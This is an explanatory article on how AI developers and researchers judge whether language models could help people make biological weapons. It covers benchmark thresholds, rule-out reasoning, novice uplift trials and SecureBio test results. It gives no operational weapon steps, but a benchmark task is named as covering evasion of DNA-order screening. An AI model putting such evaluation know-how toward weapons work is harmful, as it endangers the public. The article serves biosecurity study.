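OpenAI's rating of o1-preview shows how such scores could affect a model's release. Under its safety policy in 2024, OpenAI rated a model "medium" risk if it gave meaningful help to experts trying to create a known biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. OpenAI could release a medium-risk model without special precautions, but a high-risk model had to wait for safeguards.

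OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" in September 2024. Its reasoning, quoted by the news site Sherwood News, was that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study of this question with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before finishing it. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests: ProtocolQA, the Cloning Scenarios, and a set of questions about obscure laboratory know-how that it created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

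Luca Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy, examined this evidence in 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Righetti argued that a test like these supports OpenAI's claim only if two things are true:

1. The test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory.
2. The model clearly fails the test.

A test can serve as a rule-out test if it is easier than helping a novice with biological weapons. Any model that could give that help would pass the test, so a model that fails it cannot give the help.

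Failing a test can be stronger evidence that a model is harmless than passing it is that the model is dangerous. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model able to help novices would pass 95% of the time, and a model unable to help them would pass 60% of the time. The harmless model is then eight times as likely to fail (40% against 5%), so a failure is very reassuring. But the dangerous model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass (95% against 60%), so a pass is weak evidence of danger.

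None of OpenAI's three tests clearly met both conditions.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Arguably | No, it scored about as well as experts |
| Gryphon questions | Hard to say without sample questions | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios | Doubtful | It scored well below experts, but without their software |

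Righetti thought ProtocolQA was fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, partly because it is multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that a model couldn't help with that work, but o1-preview matched experts who had internet access. OpenAI's report did not mention the experts' score.

On the Gryphon questions, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%. Flawed questions can keep even experts far below 100%, so these scores don't necessarily mean the models failed. Righetti noted that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test for AI, were free of errors.

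The Cloning Scenarios have the opposite problem to ProtocolQA, because they may be harder than the work needed to make a biological weapon. FutureHouse wrote them with professional biologists in mind, but the cloning needed for some viruses may be simpler, and some weapons require no cloning at all. The model scored below the experts, but a model that fails these questions could still help a beginner with an easier task.

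A novice working with a model might also do better than the model alone, for example by splitting a problem into smaller parts. In an earlier OpenAI test on biological threats, novices scored 20–30% with only the internet and 50–70% when they also had GPT-4o. GPT-4o by itself later scored about 0% on what seems to have been the same test, though Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring.

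Righetti concluded that the published results were not enough to determine whether o1-preview was a medium or a high risk. Righetti also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded LAB-Bench. If anything, that connection would be a reason to promote LAB-Bench as a safety test, so it does little to explain why Righetti found its scores inconclusive.

### Anthropic's threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a threshold for concern based on the four LAB-Bench subsets it considered most relevant to expert-level skill: FigQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA and the Cloning Scenarios. A model would reach the threshold if it performed at or above human level on all four without search or DNA software. Opus 4 reached human level on three but was substantially below it on FigQA, so it did not meet the threshold.

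This rule made the threshold hard to reach. A model that can troubleshoot protocols and plan cloning might help a novice a good deal even if it reads graphs badly. Testing without tools, which a real user could have, made the threshold even harder to reach. Failing a rule-out test is reassuring only if the model would also have failed under better conditions.

Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model scored 90.7% on ProtocolQA, 85.2% on SeqQA and 75.8% on the Cloning Scenarios, all above the human baselines. It stayed below the threshold only because of FigQA, where it fell short even with the cropping tool. Opus 4.6 outscored the experts on FigQA three months later.

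Although Opus 4 had not met the LAB-Bench threshold, Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Other evidence had raised Anthropic's concern:

- **A planning trial.** Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.
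- **Expert questioning.** Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model at length and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.
- **Long virology tasks.** Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one multi-step task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability. It scored 0.72 on another, in the range that called for further evaluation.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was under that limit, but too close to it for the company to rule out the danger. Anthropic described the safeguards as precautionary and did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, gave an uplift of 1.70 times and did not get the extra safeguards.

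### From high scores to real danger

By mid-2025 models were matching or beating people on much of LAB-Bench. Inferring from these scores that models could now help amateurs make weapons reverses the rule-out argument and is much less secure.

Ho and Berg (2025), of Epoch AI, examined the inference from scores to risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They noted that ProtocolQA's errors are artificial and may not resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. The correct protocols are also public, so a would-be attacker could read the right version. Models had improved so quickly that LAB-Bench was largely saturated. Ho and Berg took low scores on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but found high scores very ambiguous.

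They considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) substantially more informative than LAB-Bench. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built this set of 322 questions, many with images, about troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online and more relevant to dangerous viruses than LAB-Bench's general biology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

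The VCT is also harder to pass by guessing. In its usual format, a model must pick out every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements (1 in 16) and 0.1% of the time with ten (1 in 1,024).

Anthropic called the VCT saturated because its models had passed the human baseline. Ho and Berg disagreed because the top score of 43.8% left plenty of room for improvement. The VCT could still distinguish better models from worse ones, but it could no longer show that a leading model was less capable than an expert.

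Sceptics have a more basic objection, which is that written questions cannot measure the many laboratory skills that come from practice, such as keeping cells uncontaminated or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Making a virus also requires a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accepted that the tests largely miss both obstacles but doubted that either was decisive, because virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other bottlenecks and many people already have access to laboratories.

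They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out, so they thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. Someone who wants proof of danger before accepting the drawbacks of safeguards could agree with their reading of the evidence and still reject the precautions.

### Trials with novices

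A more direct approach is to measure how much models help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this for work on a computer. It compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks that included LAB-Bench and the VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

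On LAB-Bench, novices using models scored 42.2%, while the best model working alone scored 60.5%, so a model's score is not a reliable measure of what its users can do. A novice has to decide which answer to trust, and may reject a correct one.

Novices with models did no better than novices without them on a long virology task for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. This fits Ho and Berg's point that a model adds less when people already have the right instructions, but the result is harder to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and models sometimes refused to help. The study was also small. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the written and multiple-choice tests.

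None of this involved hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety filters, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and cloning questions.

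Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no protocols and no human guidance. Their tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
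| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the group with models got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

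So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them. The result makes a very large uplift unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Because the trial used newer and stronger models than o1-preview, it also suggests that OpenAI was probably right about o1-preview and novices, even though OpenAI's own tests had not shown this.

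The result surprised forecasters and experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 of them to predict it. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

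One explanation for the low success rate was that text cannot teach manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague challenged this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 6, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They started with a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill: choosing which of 17 supplied pieces would fit together into the intended product.

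The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 made the correct DNA, a success rate of 21%, which made bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate among them was 41%. This figure may overstate how easy the bench work was, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

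Choosing the pieces is much like answering a Cloning Scenarios question, and Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had reached human level on those. But a benchmark question contains all the necessary information in precise technical language, while a novice may leave out a sequence or fail to notice a bad answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models do, and made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones avoid, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. Parry's respondents, who did not have this evidence, had expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

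### What developers assume now

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, returned to the rule-out argument in a post for the AI testing organization METR (2026). Companies could dismiss the risk while models scored below experts, but they could no longer do so on the basis of most biology benchmarks. Righetti proposed running laboratory trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to reuse on new models, but it loses much of its value for ruling out danger once those models outscore experts.

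Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It finds it harder to judge whether a model could replace scarce experts or strengthen a state weapons programme. For Opus 4.5, it ran a planning trial with doctoral-level experts and measured an uplift of 1.97 times, just below its warning level of 2. The plans still averaged 5.8 critical failures, and any one of these would probably have made a plan unworkable. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

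Developers also draw heavily on SecureBio's tests. In April 2026 SecureBio ran them on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 result |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0%, above every expert tested |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2%, above every expert tested |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with high-concern viruses | 64.7%, above every expert tested |
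| World Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, in free text | 53.2%, above nearly every expert tested |
| ABC-Bench | Designing DNA, evading checks on DNA orders, programming a laboratory robot | Above the median expert on all three tasks |
| ABLE | Using specialized AI tools to design proteins | Unclear, because the model often refused |

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on the sceptics' point about manual skill. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and a person set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments. Someone with such a machine would need less skill with a pipette, though the experiments covered only one routine procedure.

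LAB-Bench still appears in safety reports, usually alongside more specialized tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists LitQA, ProtocolQA and SeqQA, along with private tests that are closer to dangerous work.

The original rule-out argument can still work for weaker models. Amazon reports in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) that its model scored 49% on ProtocolQA, about 30 points below FutureHouse's experts. If better prompting or tools would not have closed that gap, Nova 2.0 Lite clearly failed a fairly easy test, which o1-preview did not.
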